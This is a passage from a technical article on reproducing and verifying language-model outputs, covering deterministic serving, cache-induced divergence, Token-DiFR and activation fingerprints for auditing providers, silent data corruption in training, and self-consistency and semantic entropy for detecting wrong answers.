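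This is duplicate checking inside the server, with a different response to a mismatch. EDVAC had to stop because a mismatch meant one of its units had failed, and there was no way to tell which. In LLM-42 a mismatch normally means only that two sound computations rounded differently. LLM-42 keeps the verifier's token because the verifier will produce the same token next time, not because that token is more likely to be right.

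With one request in 11 needing a repeatable answer, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, close to the ordinary speed. The server had to regenerate about 7 per cent of tokens when it checked them in stretches of 32, but 46 per cent when it checked 256 at a time, because an early mismatch forces it to discard all the later tokens in that stretch. Gond and colleagues therefore check short stretches from several requests in one pass. In their prototype, each verification still briefly holds up all the other requests, and the server can't reuse its work from earlier turns of a conversation.

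### Caches and compressed models

Most servers do reuse that work. When a request begins with text that the server has already processed, the server takes the intermediate results from its prefix cache and computes only the new part. This saves a lot of computation for AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps and send the whole growing record with each one. But the server may add numbers in a different order when it uses stored results than when it computes them afresh, so the cache is another reason two identical requests can produce different outputs.

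*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured how often caching changes a model's output on 80 agent tasks. The experiment sent requests one at a time, at temperature zero, to rule out differences caused by batch size or sampling. With the cache off, repeating the whole workload produced identical tokens in all ten combinations of model, number format and serving software. With the cache on, Qwen2.5-7B took a different course from the uncached run in 37.4 per cent of tasks.

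That figure is for a model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are stored with 16 bits each. Many people who run models on their own machines use quantized versions, which use fewer bits per weight to save memory. With four-bit weights, the share of tasks that diverged rose to 82.5 per cent.

With coarser weights, close calls between tokens were at most about 1.2 times as common, but the cache's effect on the gap between the two leading logits was nearly five times as large at three bits as at 16. When the four-bit weights were expanded back into a 16-bit format and run on the 16-bit kernels, only 33.4 per cent of tasks diverged. The extra divergence therefore came mainly from the arithmetic that the software uses for quantized weights, not from the weights' loss of precision. The experiment tested quantization only in llama.cpp, and other programs may behave differently.

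The variation was not random, because the cached runs repeated exactly when each request started from the same cache state, although they still differed from the uncached runs. The cache contents are in effect a hidden part of the input, so two runs with the same prompt can have different inputs, whereas both EDVAC units read theirs from the same memory.

A second cache in llama.cpp, which stores whole conversations and is on by default, made the output less repeatable. When the workload ran again, 31 of the 80 tasks took a different course with this cache on, compared with only one with it off. Switching it off added about 5 per cent to the average response time, whereas giving up reuse altogether tripled it. For a repeatable test, switching off the second cache and resetting the rest between runs seems better than giving up all reuse.

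### When an agent takes many steps

Small differences add up over a task. At 16 bits, the cache changed the model's output on only 3.5 per cent of single mathematics questions, against 37.4 per cent of agent tasks, which took about ten requests each. If every request had an independent 3.5 per cent chance of diverging, the chance that at least one of ten would diverge is

$$1 - 0.965^{10} \approx 0.30$$

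so compounding alone could explain most of the gap. I wouldn't lean on this formula too hard, however: at four bits, where about 45 per cent of single questions diverged, it predicts that more than 99 per cent of tasks would diverge, well above the 82.5 per cent observed. Steps in an agent task aren't much like mathematics questions.

 

A changed token also matters more in an agent, because it may be part of an action. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give the example of a customer-support agent. Given the same message, the agent may ask a clarifying question in one run, look up the account in another and recommend passing the case to a person in a third. Each run then receives different information, so later inputs differ too. Even two runs that choose the same action can diverge if a web page or database has changed between them, and fixing the seed can't prevent that.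 An exact rerun of an agent therefore requires a recording of what its tools returned the first time.

### What a customer of a closed service can fix

A user of a commercial model service controls the prompt, often the temperature and sometimes the seed. The provider controls the batch, the kernels, the hardware and most of the caching.

Providers are fairly open about the consequences. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* offers a seed for outputs that are "(mostly) deterministic" and a fingerprint, a code returned with each answer. Microsoft's *Reproducible output*, which covers OpenAI models on Microsoft's service, explains that the fingerprint identifies the configuration that produced the answer. It describes the seed as a best effort and warns that longer outputs are generally less repeatable, which fits what Fu and Martínez's group found about close calls. The seed itself may be withdrawn. In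 *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that it is deprecated in one interface and missing from another.

Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page on the temperature setting, says that even at a temperature of zero the results "will not be fully deterministic". Cohere's *Predictable outputs* promises that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, though an update to the model may invalidate the seed.

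A customer can keep the prompt and settings fixed, ask for short answers and record the fingerprint where there is one. If the fingerprint has changed, a change in the provider's system may explain a mismatch. If it hasn't, the cause could equally be a fault, a busy hour or a different cache, and the customer can't tell which. Anyone who needs an exact comparison is better off running an open model on a machine they control. The simplest method is then to process one request at a time with the cache off, which is reliable but slow.

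### Deterministic serving at the end of 2026

The faster methods are improving quickly but still need care. vLLM, another widely used serving program, has a batch-invariant mode that users must switch on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the mode as a beta feature and lists the models it has been validated on.

That list is worth checking. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared logits bit for bit while varying the batch, the caching and how the server divided up the text. On Llama-3.1-8B, which is on vLLM's list, vLLM's deterministic mode matched every time. SGLang's deterministic mode also matched every time with one attention kernel. With another kernel, it matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between generating a text token by token and processing the same text in one go. On Gemma3-4B, which isn't on vLLM's list, both programs' modes produced mismatches in every kind of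 test. A mismatch in the logits can change the text, but doesn't always. The group's own serving program, also called Vosti, comes with machine-checked proofs that batching and caching can't alter the logits, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

The slowdown has shrunk considerably since the first batch-invariant kernels. Detent, from Xin and Feng's group, keeps the fast kernels but chooses which ones to use in advance, so the choice no longer depends on the batch. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as an ordinary server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes, although the highest of those figures came from overloaded servers. It was also faster than LLM-42 on live traffic, even when only 2 per cent of LLM-42's requests had to be repeatable. Two other systems, *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026), keep the shape of the batch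 constant so that ordinary kernels give the same output each time.

Detent's outputs match only within one deployment, which means the same model, type of GPU, software version and choice of kernels. An exact rerun on a second machine therefore needs a machine set up in the same way. (If the machines differ, a checker can fix the seed and allow for small numerical differences.)

### What an exact match proves

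On a system that really is deterministic, a mismatch shows, as it did on EDVAC, that something went wrong in at least one of the runs. A match shows that the second run repeated the first run's computation, but not that either run computed what the model specifies. Qin and colleagues state that a system can meet their definition of determinism and still produce the wrong logits. For instance, two servers with the same compiler bug could produce the same wrong logits.

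An exact match does not test whether the answer is true. Determinism can even hide an error that ordinary variation would have exposed. If a fixed seed leads a model to one of its occasional wrong answers to the car-wash question, every exact rerun will repeat the advice to walk. Runs with different seeds could disagree, which would give the owner a reason to doubt the answer.

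## Checking a rerun that matches only approximately

Someone checking a provider's work rarely has the same GPUs, software and batches, so even a faithful rerun will differ in places because of rounding. The comparator must accept these harmless differences and still catch faults.

It can't do this by requiring the whole text to match. Suppose that each token of a sound rerun has a 98 per cent chance of matching, independently of the others. The chance that all 300 tokens of an answer match is

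$$0.98^{300} \approx 0.002$$

so the comparator would raise a false alarm on about 99.8 per cent of sound answers. Judging by a single token doesn't work either, because a faulty system gets most tokens right. If a badly compressed model matches on 93 per cent of tokens, one mismatch is weak evidence of anything. Over 300 tokens, though, the sound system would produce about 6 mismatches and the compressed one about 21.

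### Token-DiFR step by step

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Token-DiFR that adds up evidence in this way but also measures how bad each mismatch is. The method involves a provider who ran the model and a verifier who has a trusted copy of it.

The method depends on how the software makes its random choices. Many serving programs, including vLLM, draw a separate random number for every candidate token, multiply it by the temperature, add it to the token's logit and pick the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow a pattern called the Gumbel distribution, which gives each token exactly the chance of winning that the usual formula for probabilities would give it. The check then runs like this:

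1. The provider and the verifier agree on the model, its settings and the seed, so both have the same random numbers at every position.
2. The provider writes the answer in the normal way and hands over the finished text.
3. The verifier feeds the prompt and the whole answer to the trusted copy in one pass, which yields the logits at every position. This is often three to five times as fast as writing the text. Every position builds on the provider's own text, so one mismatch doesn't spoil the comparison of later tokens.
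4. At each position, the verifier adds the random numbers to the logits and finds the token that the trusted copy would have chosen.
5. The verifier scores the gap between that token's total and the total of the token the provider actually gave. The score is zero if they are the same token. A cap on very large gaps stops a few extreme values from dominating the result.
6. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold, which comes from runs known to be sound.

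The score at one position, before the cap, is

$$\delta = (z_v + T g_v) - (z_p + T g_p)$$

where $z$ is a token's logit in the trusted copy, $g$ is its random number and $T$ is the temperature. The subscript $v$ marks the verifier's token and $p$ the provider's.

Take the question about the number of minutes in two hours again, at a temperature of 1, with made-up random numbers:

| Candidate | Logit | Random number | Total | Score if the provider gave this token |
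|---|---|---|---|---|
| "120" | 3 | 0.30 | 3.30 | 0 |
| "There" | 2 | 1.28 | 3.28 | 0.02 |
| "Two" | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.80 |

The trusted copy would choose "120". If the provider's answer begins with "There", the score is only 0.02, which a tiny rounding difference in the provider's logits would explain. If it begins with "Two", the score is 1.80, and rounding is a poor explanation. That score still doesn't prove a fault. On Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three open models that Karvonen and colleagues tested, about one token in 10,000 from a sound run scored 1.9 or more.

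### How many tokens the check needs

In most of the sound setups, over 98 per cent of tokens matched. When the provider's model had been quantized to four bits per weight, 92 or 93 per cent matched. Even with the wrong seed, 76 to 85 per cent matched, because for much of the text the model gives one token nearly all the probability.

Karvonen and colleagues use the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the scores separate faulty systems from sound ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from a faulty system scores higher than a randomly chosen batch from a sound one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every faulty batch scores higher than every sound one. With 300 tokens per batch, the AUC for four-bit quantization was above 0.999.

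That figure is a little flattering, because the AUC takes in every possible threshold, including ones that would raise far too many false alarms. The paper also gives a stricter AUC that counts only thresholds with false alarms on at most 1 per cent of sound batches. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check, with four-bit weights and with a subtler change, an eight-bit cache for intermediate results:

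| Tokens per batch | Four-bit weights | Four-bit weights, strict | Eight-bit cache | Eight-bit cache, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

EDVAC's check covered each addition separately. Token-DiFR can assess a system reliably from thousands of tokens, but it is much less informative about one short answer. A provider or customer can still check a small random sample of a server's output to find a fault that affects all of it.

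Rare faults are harder to detect because averaging dilutes them. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that ignored the logits on 1 per cent of tokens and picked one of the top two candidates at random. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score did not reveal the bug. When they used only the largest scores, roughly one in 10,000, they detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. A verifier who doesn't know what fault to expect should therefore summarise the scores in more than one way, which takes almost no extra computation once the logits are available.

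### Deciding what counts as noise

The threshold has to be wide enough for every setup the verifier will accept. For the two smaller models in the experiments, mixing GPUs and serving programs made almost no difference, but for Qwen3-30B-A3B it mattered a lot. When provider and verifier used the same type of GPU and the same software, about 99.9 per cent of tokens matched. The share fell to 97 per cent when the provider used an older type of GPU, and to 95 per cent when it used Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM. With the eight-bit cache, which the experiment treated as a fault, 96 per cent matched.

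A threshold that accepts Hugging Face's software on this model will therefore make the eight-bit cache hard to catch. Karvonen and colleagues left Hugging Face out of their main set of sound runs for that reason. Even then, the mixture of GPUs hid a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, which the same check caught within a few thousand tokens when the hardware matched. Statistics can't settle whether a correct program that rounds very differently is harmless or faulty, so the user has to decide. Any difference the user accepts as noise can also hide real faults of the same size.

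The same problem came up in November 2025, when the group checked five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B to the public. The group used a temperature of zero, so it needed no seed. Groq's output was close to that of the full 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's resembled that of an eight-bit model, as advertised. The other three diverged more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, wrapped users' messages in an older template with an older system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). That probably explains much of their divergence, and giving the model different instructions is not evidence of faulty computation.

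A dishonest provider could pass such an audit by running the proper model only for requests at temperature zero. The verifier also needs the model's weights, so customers of closed models can't use the method, though the companies that own those models can use it on their own servers.

### Would it have caught Anthropic's serving bugs?

The faults on Claude's servers in 2025 show why a company might want to make such checks. Misrouting began on 5 August, initially affecting 0.8 per cent of requests to one model, and Anthropic deployed the main fix on 4 September. At first it couldn't distinguish users' complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it later concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations.

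The compiler bug had a longer history. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. On the TPUs, some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different steps could identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes missing from the candidates. Anthropic worked around this in December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. The change exposed a second bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens.

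Token-DiFR seems well suited to a bug like this. If the leading token has a logit of 12 and the runner-up has 4, dropping the leader produces a score of around 8, far more than rounding would. The score stays high even if Claude then recovers from the mistake. Such recoveries were part of why Anthropic's evaluations missed the bug. But the trusted copy has to be free of the bug. A copy on GPUs would avoid a fault in the TPU compiler, but it would add rounding differences and need a wider threshold. Karvonen and colleagues tested only simulated bugs in open models, so how well this would work for Claude is a guess.

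Rerunning a request cannot detect some drops in quality. InfoQ (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction limiting Claude's final responses to 100 words. Broader tests later showed a 3 per cent fall in quality, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days. The servers were following Anthropic's specification, so a rerun with the same instruction would have matched.

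### Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers

When provider and verifier choose the same token, Token-DiFR cannot detect small errors in the computation that led to it. A more sensitive check compares activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes before its logits. Storing them all would take too much space, so the provider sends a compressed fingerprint.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer, once every 32 tokens, because rounding disturbs large values less. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, the exponent, which sets a number's rough size, matched for 99.5 per cent of the top 128 values and 91.5 per cent of all 4,096. A polynomial encodes the positions and values of the top 128 in a 258-byte fingerprint. The verifier recomputes the activations in one pass and accepts the fingerprint if the differences stay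 below fixed limits.

Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detected changes of model, prompt or numerical precision with 100 per cent accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues disagree, saying that TOPLOC's single set of limits fails to catch small changes such as quantization. The problem seems to be the limits rather than the fingerprint, because Karvonen's group detected four-bit quantization from the same activations within a few tokens once they fitted a threshold to each model. Their own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, combines all the activations into a few numbers using a random projection that both parties share. It reached an AUC above 0.999 for four-bit quantization with just two tokens.

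A major limitation of fingerprints is that they don't check how each token was chosen. They show that running the model on the text gives these activations, but not that the model would have written the text. A server with Anthropic's compiler bug could pass the check, because the activations would be correct for whatever text the server produced.

Both kinds of fingerprint require the verifier to run the model. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a small network to recognise one model's activations. The check takes under 0.01 seconds per query, wrongly flags an honest provider less than 5 per cent of the time and misses a substituted model less than 3 per cent of the time. However, those tests replaced the whole model with a smaller one, which is a much bigger change than a rounding bug.

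Sun and colleagues also considered asking two providers and comparing their answers. They rejected the idea because it doubles the cost and honest providers can give different answers. The two providers might also have the same owner, who could return matching answers from a cheaper model.

### Statistical tests and mathematical proofs

Without a seed or fingerprint, a verifier can still test whether a provider's answers, taken together, look like the trusted model's usual output. Karvonen and colleagues discuss two such tests. Model Equality Testing compares two collections of answers using only their text. The Rank-based Uniformity Test compares each of the provider's answers with about 100 from a trusted copy, but still couldn't reliably distinguish an eight-bit model from the original.

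Tests like these are also easier to fool, because many different texts have the same statistics. Karvonen's group tried a simple test that measures how improbable the provider's tokens are on average. When they adjusted a quantized model's temperature so that its average matched the sound model's, the test did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the quantization. The simple test did better in one case, detecting the small temperature change that Token-DiFR missed on mixed hardware.

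A cryptographic proof allows no tolerance. The provider supplies mathematical evidence that a specified calculation gave the stated result, and the verifier can check the evidence without repeating the calculation. However, these proofs are slow to produce. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. Ong and colleagues multiply such figures by 2,000 tokens and estimate that proving a single answer would take weeks. That estimate is probably too high, because one pass over a finished answer covers all its tokens. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) found that doubling a text from 8 to 16 tokens increased the time needed to prepare the proof only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds, though these texts were very short.

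Lim and Yong reduce the work further by proving only part of the calculation. They divided a run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 into 163 parts, had the provider commit to the values at every boundary, and then proved five parts: the first, the last and three chosen at random. The proof took 21 minutes to produce and 46 seconds to check. If exactly one of the 161 parts between the first and last is wrong, the chance of picking it is 3 in 161, or under 2 per cent. The proof applies to a version of the model that uses fixed-point arithmetic, with a set number of digits after the point. In their tests, this version and the ordinary one had the same most probable token only about 85 per cent of the time. A valid proof therefore doesn't show that the ordinary model would have given the same answer.

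| Method | What the verifier needs | What it can catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | The weights, and the seed unless the temperature is zero | Faults in the logits or in the choice of token | One pass over each sampled answer |
| TOPLOC or Activation-DiFR | The weights and the provider's fingerprints | Faults in the model's calculations, but not in the choice of token | One pass, plus about 8 bytes per token for TOPLOC |
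| SVIP | A specially trained network and the provider's fingerprints | A different model | Training the network for each model |
| Distribution tests | Many answers from the provider and a trusted copy | Larger changes in what the model tends to write | Up to 100 reference answers per prompt |
| Cryptographic proof | A proof from the provider, but no weights | Any error in the parts proved | Minutes or more of extra computation per proof |

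Token-DiFR is the obvious first choice for an open model with a known seed. It needs no changes to the provider's software, and it is the only practical method here that covers the whole process from prompt to token.

### Chips that miscalculate

Silent data corruption has received most attention in training, where weights change at every step and one wrong number can affect all later steps. Training also occupies thousands of chips for weeks. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) cite Meta's report of six interruptions from this cause in 54 days and Google's estimate of one event every week or two.

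Testing the chips beforehand doesn't solve the problem, because the faults can depend on data, voltage and temperature, and may appear only after months of use (Meta, 2025). Even if parity covered the arithmetic, it would be of limited help, because it can miss errors that flip more than one bit. In the simulations behind *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, most of the corruptions that flipped bits flipped more than one.

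Ma and colleagues ran an experiment very close to EDVAC's check. They paired each of 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests with a healthy one. Both servers in a pair trained the same model in step, using software that fixed the order of every operation so that two healthy servers always gave identical results. After each block of the model, the researchers compared the two outputs and then overwrote the faulty server's values with the healthy server's. Both servers therefore began the next block with the same inputs, just as EDVAC's arithmetic units got the same inputs from their shared memory. The researchers always ran the comparison on the healthy server so that they could trust it.

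Three of the 15 faulty servers showed no mismatch in this test. On the worst server, nearly 3 per cent of the values from one type of block were wrong. When the faulty servers trained without correction, their loss, the usual measure of progress, stayed similar to that of the healthy servers, but their weights drifted away from the healthy servers' weights. In later fine-tuning, some faulty servers showed sudden jumps in the loss, which in a few cases ruined the model. An engineer who watches only the loss can therefore miss the corruption until it has already damaged the model.

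ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, uses duplicate checking to find such chips in its own training jobs. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, report that standard stress tests missed over 60 per cent of the company's defective GPUs. When a job behaves suspiciously, their system divides the machines into two groups, gives both the same data and checks that fingerprints of the results match bit for bit at several points. A mismatch shows which part of the job is affected, and a second replay against healthy machines narrows the fault to one GPU. The system has dealt with 40 incidents.

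Exact comparison was essential here because ordinary variation can be larger than the fault. In one test, changing the number of GPUs altered the loss more than a defective GPU did. Making the training deterministic changed the time per step by less than 0.01 per cent, whereas making serving deterministic slows it far more. One likely reason is that a training job's batches have a fixed size, while a public server's batches vary with the requests it receives.

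Running everything twice would still double the computation. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe another ByteDance system, AEGIS, which starts with a check that takes little compute and tolerates small differences. It repeats a calculation exactly only if the result looks suspicious. The first check works out the sum of the entries in a matrix product in two ways. Multiplying the row (1, 2) by a matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives (19, 22), which adds up to 41. Adding up each row of the matrix first gives 11 and 15, and 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 is also 41. If a chip had returned 23 instead of 22, the sums would differ.

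With real numbers, the two sums also differ because of rounding. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) notes that the rounding in stored 16-bit results is too large for this kind of check to work. AEGIS avoids this problem by taking the sum from the chip's internal 32-bit totals, before the final rounding. Its threshold doubles after a suspicious difference and falls again after a period without one. AEGIS then delays the exact replay until the GPU would otherwise be idle.

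AEGIS also checks calculations that training already does twice. To save memory, the software often discards intermediate results and recomputes them later. AEGIS keeps a small fingerprint of the first version and compares it with the second. This duplicate check adds almost no overhead.

In 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs while slowing training by 0.86 per cent. The faults were all intermittent. One GPU that had corrupted a job went wrong in only one of 50 repeats of a small training run. Intermittence makes a faulty chip hard to catch in advance, but it helps a replay expose an error, because the chip will usually get the same calculation right the second time.

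Other methods found only one more incident after AEGIS was in place. This is encouraging, but a corruption small enough to pass every check wouldn't appear in either count. One of the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined produced errors smaller than 0.001, which later calculations could easily absorb. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, also found that some corruption behaves like harmless numerical noise. Their method targets the harmful kind by recomputing the latest training step when an update to the weights looks dangerous. In models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, this limited the damage from faults they introduced deliberately.

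## Asking the same model again and comparing the answers

The random draws that make an exact rerun difficult can help show whether an answer is reliable. If a model gives the same answer with ten different seeds, the answer doesn't depend on the choice of seed. If the ten answers contradict each other, some must be wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets. The model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong.

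### Taking a vote

In self-consistency, the software samples several answers to a question and returns the most common one. Wang, Wei and colleagues tested this in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They prompted models to write out their reasoning and end with "The answer is" followed by the answer. They sampled 40 outputs per question and counted the first number after those words in each output as a vote. They expected different lines of correct reasoning to reach the same number, and mistakes to lead to many different numbers. With Google's PaLM-540B, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 56.5 per cent with a single answer to 74.4 per cent with voting.

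If the wrong answers differ enough from one another, the right answer can win the vote without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30 per cent of the time, but whose right answer still wins if its wrong answers are all different.

Newer models make fewer errors for a vote to correct. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that 20 samples improved Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points on questions that combine facts from several documents, at about 20 times the cost. On a mathematics test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 98 per cent with one sample to 99.6 per cent with 15. Loo considers the extra sampling wasteful, and for most purposes it probably is. It did remove four-fifths of the errors on the mathematics test, though that was only a handful of questions.

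In 2022, Wang and colleagues gave more weight to answers that the model produced with high probability. This method scored 74.1 per cent, no better than a plain vote. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tried seven such methods on eight newer models and five tests, and none was significantly better than counting votes. One likely reason is that the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes it. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, looked at samples in which Qwen2.5-7B disagreed with its own most common answer to a multiple-choice question. In the median case, the letter it gave was still at least 700 million times as probable as the next most likely letter.

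### Checking each statement against fresh samples

A vote works only if the answers are short enough to tally. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) wanted to check longer texts, so for *SelfCheckGPT* they had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages. Human checkers found 73 per cent of the 1,908 sentences at least partly inaccurate.

To check a passage, SelfCheckGPT has the model write 20 more passages from the same prompt at a temperature of 1. For each sentence in the original, it then asks a language model whether each new passage supports the sentence. Each "yes" counts as 0 and each "no" as 1, and the sentence's score is the average. If 4 of the 20 passages support the claim that someone was born in Leeds and 16 don't, the claim scores 0.8. This method found inaccurate sentences considerably better than those based on GPT-3's token probabilities, but it takes about 160 yes-or-no questions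 to check a typical passage of eight sentences.

The yes-or-no version can't distinguish a passage that contradicts the claim from one that doesn't mention it. A true but minor detail may get a high score because few of the new passages include it. Another version uses a model trained to judge entailment (whether one text implies another) and scores only how far each new passage contradicts the sentence.

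### Measuring the spread of meanings

Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and calculates how widely they are spread across the groups. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question at a temperature of 1. Two answers went into the same group if each entailed the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" counted as the same answer. The simplest version of the formula uses only the size of each group:

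$$SE = -\sum_c \frac{n_c}{M}\ln\frac{n_c}{M}$$

where $M$ is the number of answers and $n_c$ is the number in group $c$. Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1:

| Group | Share of answers | Contribution to the entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 answers | 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.250 |
| 2 answers | 0.2 | 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.322 |
| 1 answer | 0.1 | 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if they all meant different things. An EDVAC-style comparator would also give 2.30 for ten correct answers in ten different wordings, because it would put each in its own group.

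Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a measure based on exact wording. The approach still works on newer models. Althoubi computed the entropy of eight answers from models in the Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Gemma 3 families, grouping the answers by their final number or letter, and got average AUCs between 0.83 and 0.88.

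For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split a biography into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and then sampled three new answers to each question. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a shorter method, sorting 25 fresh samples by whether they support a claim, contradict it or do neither, and computing the entropy of those three groups. Oddly, this makes the entropy zero whether all 25 samples support the claim or all contradict it. SelfCheckGPT would give the worst possible score to a claim that every sample contradicted.

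### Building the comparator

The comparator can check numbers and multiple-choice letters for an exact match, but software first has to find the answer in the text. Any output it misreads looks like a disagreement. On a test with four options per question, one of Althoubi's models appeared to give 20 different answers, but only four remained after he removed the outputs that the software couldn't match to an option.

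Normalising the answers before comparing them removes many of the false alarms from equivalent pairs such as "1/2" and "0.5", but the rules cover only the variations that somebody thought of.

Comparing free-text answers requires a model that judges meaning. Farquhar and colleagues tested a small model trained on entailment and GPT-3.5, and chose GPT-3.5 because it agreed well with people. The comparator has to test entailment in both directions, because one answer can imply another without meaning the same thing. This strictness can cause false alarms. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave the full date, 1 October 1998, while others gave only the year. The full date implies the year but not the other way round, so the comparator put the answers in separate groups and flagged the question, although all of them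 were right.

The method compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, in both directions, so the number of judgements depends on how much the answers vary. Ten answers with the same meaning need 18 judgements, and ten that all differ in meaning need 90. The choice of judge can also change the groups, and so the entropy. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a set of tests for methods that detect false statements, uses a different entailment model from some earlier versions of semantic entropy, so its scores may not be directly comparable with theirs.

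Loo had a second model read all the samples and pick the most consistent answer, which makes the comparator harder to inspect. Flash-Lite's accuracy on mathematics fell slightly with more than 15 samples. Loo attributes the drop to the extra samples, but the model that picked the answers could equally be the cause.

### One question that repetition helps and one that it doesn't

Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 70 per cent of runs and another in 5 per cent. For simplicity, assume that each question has only one possible wrong answer and that the runs are independent.

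| | Right in 70% of runs | Right in 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| A second run disagrees with a wrong first answer | 70% | 5% |
| A vote of 5 gives the right answer | 84% | 0.1% |
| A vote of 11 gives the right answer | 92% | Under 0.001% |
| Ten runs all give the same wrong answer | Under 0.001% | 60% |

On the first question, the errors are sampling errors, and every extra run helps. On the second, the error is systematic, and voting makes a correct answer less likely. A single run would be right one time in 20, but a vote of five would be right only about once in 860. Sixty per cent of the time, all ten runs give the same wrong answer, which is a false agreement with a semantic entropy of zero.

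In the other 40 per cent of cases, at least one of the ten runs gives the right answer. A vote discards that answer, but a check for any disagreement would flag the case. That check would flag a question that the model gets right 95 per cent of the time just as often, because the answers split in the same proportion.

Bahuguna measured how often voting does harm, using 198 very hard science questions and 64 sampled answers to each. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 per cent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 per cent for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen, because voting helped a lot on a few questions. Both models are small, and the questions were too hard for them, so voting probably does harm much less often when a stronger model answers ordinary questions.

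### How many errors are consistent

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models every question in a general-knowledge test ten times. They called a model consistent on a question if at least nine of the ten answers matched. The last column below, calculated from their rounded figures, gives the share of wrong answers that checking for consistency would have exposed.

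| Model and temperature | Consistent and right | Consistent and wrong | Inconsistent but right | Inconsistent and wrong | Errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, 0.3 | 80% | 18% | 1% | 1% | About 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 1.0 | 78% | 16% | 2% | 4% | About 20% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, 0.3 | 81% | 15% | 2% | 2% | About 12% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, 1.0 | 77% | 10% | 6% | 7% | About 41% |

Most of the errors were consistent, so asking again would have missed them. But a higher temperature exposed several times as many errors as a low one, and Qwen's average accuracy fell only from 82.6 to 82.3 per cent. A very low temperature is therefore a poor choice for anyone who uses disagreement between answers to detect errors. Raising the temperature doesn't suit every model, though, as Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 59 to 43 per cent. The models had to give a letter straight away, and their answers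 might have varied more if they had reasoned first.

A more consistent model isn't necessarily more accurate. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on very hard science questions, with 50 samples of each. On average, 89 per cent of GPT-4.1's samples gave its most common answer, which was right 48 per cent of the time. For the mini model, the figures were 82 per cent and 52 per cent. When at least 80 per cent of the mini model's samples agreed, their answer was wrong in 39 per cent of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 28 per cent with it.

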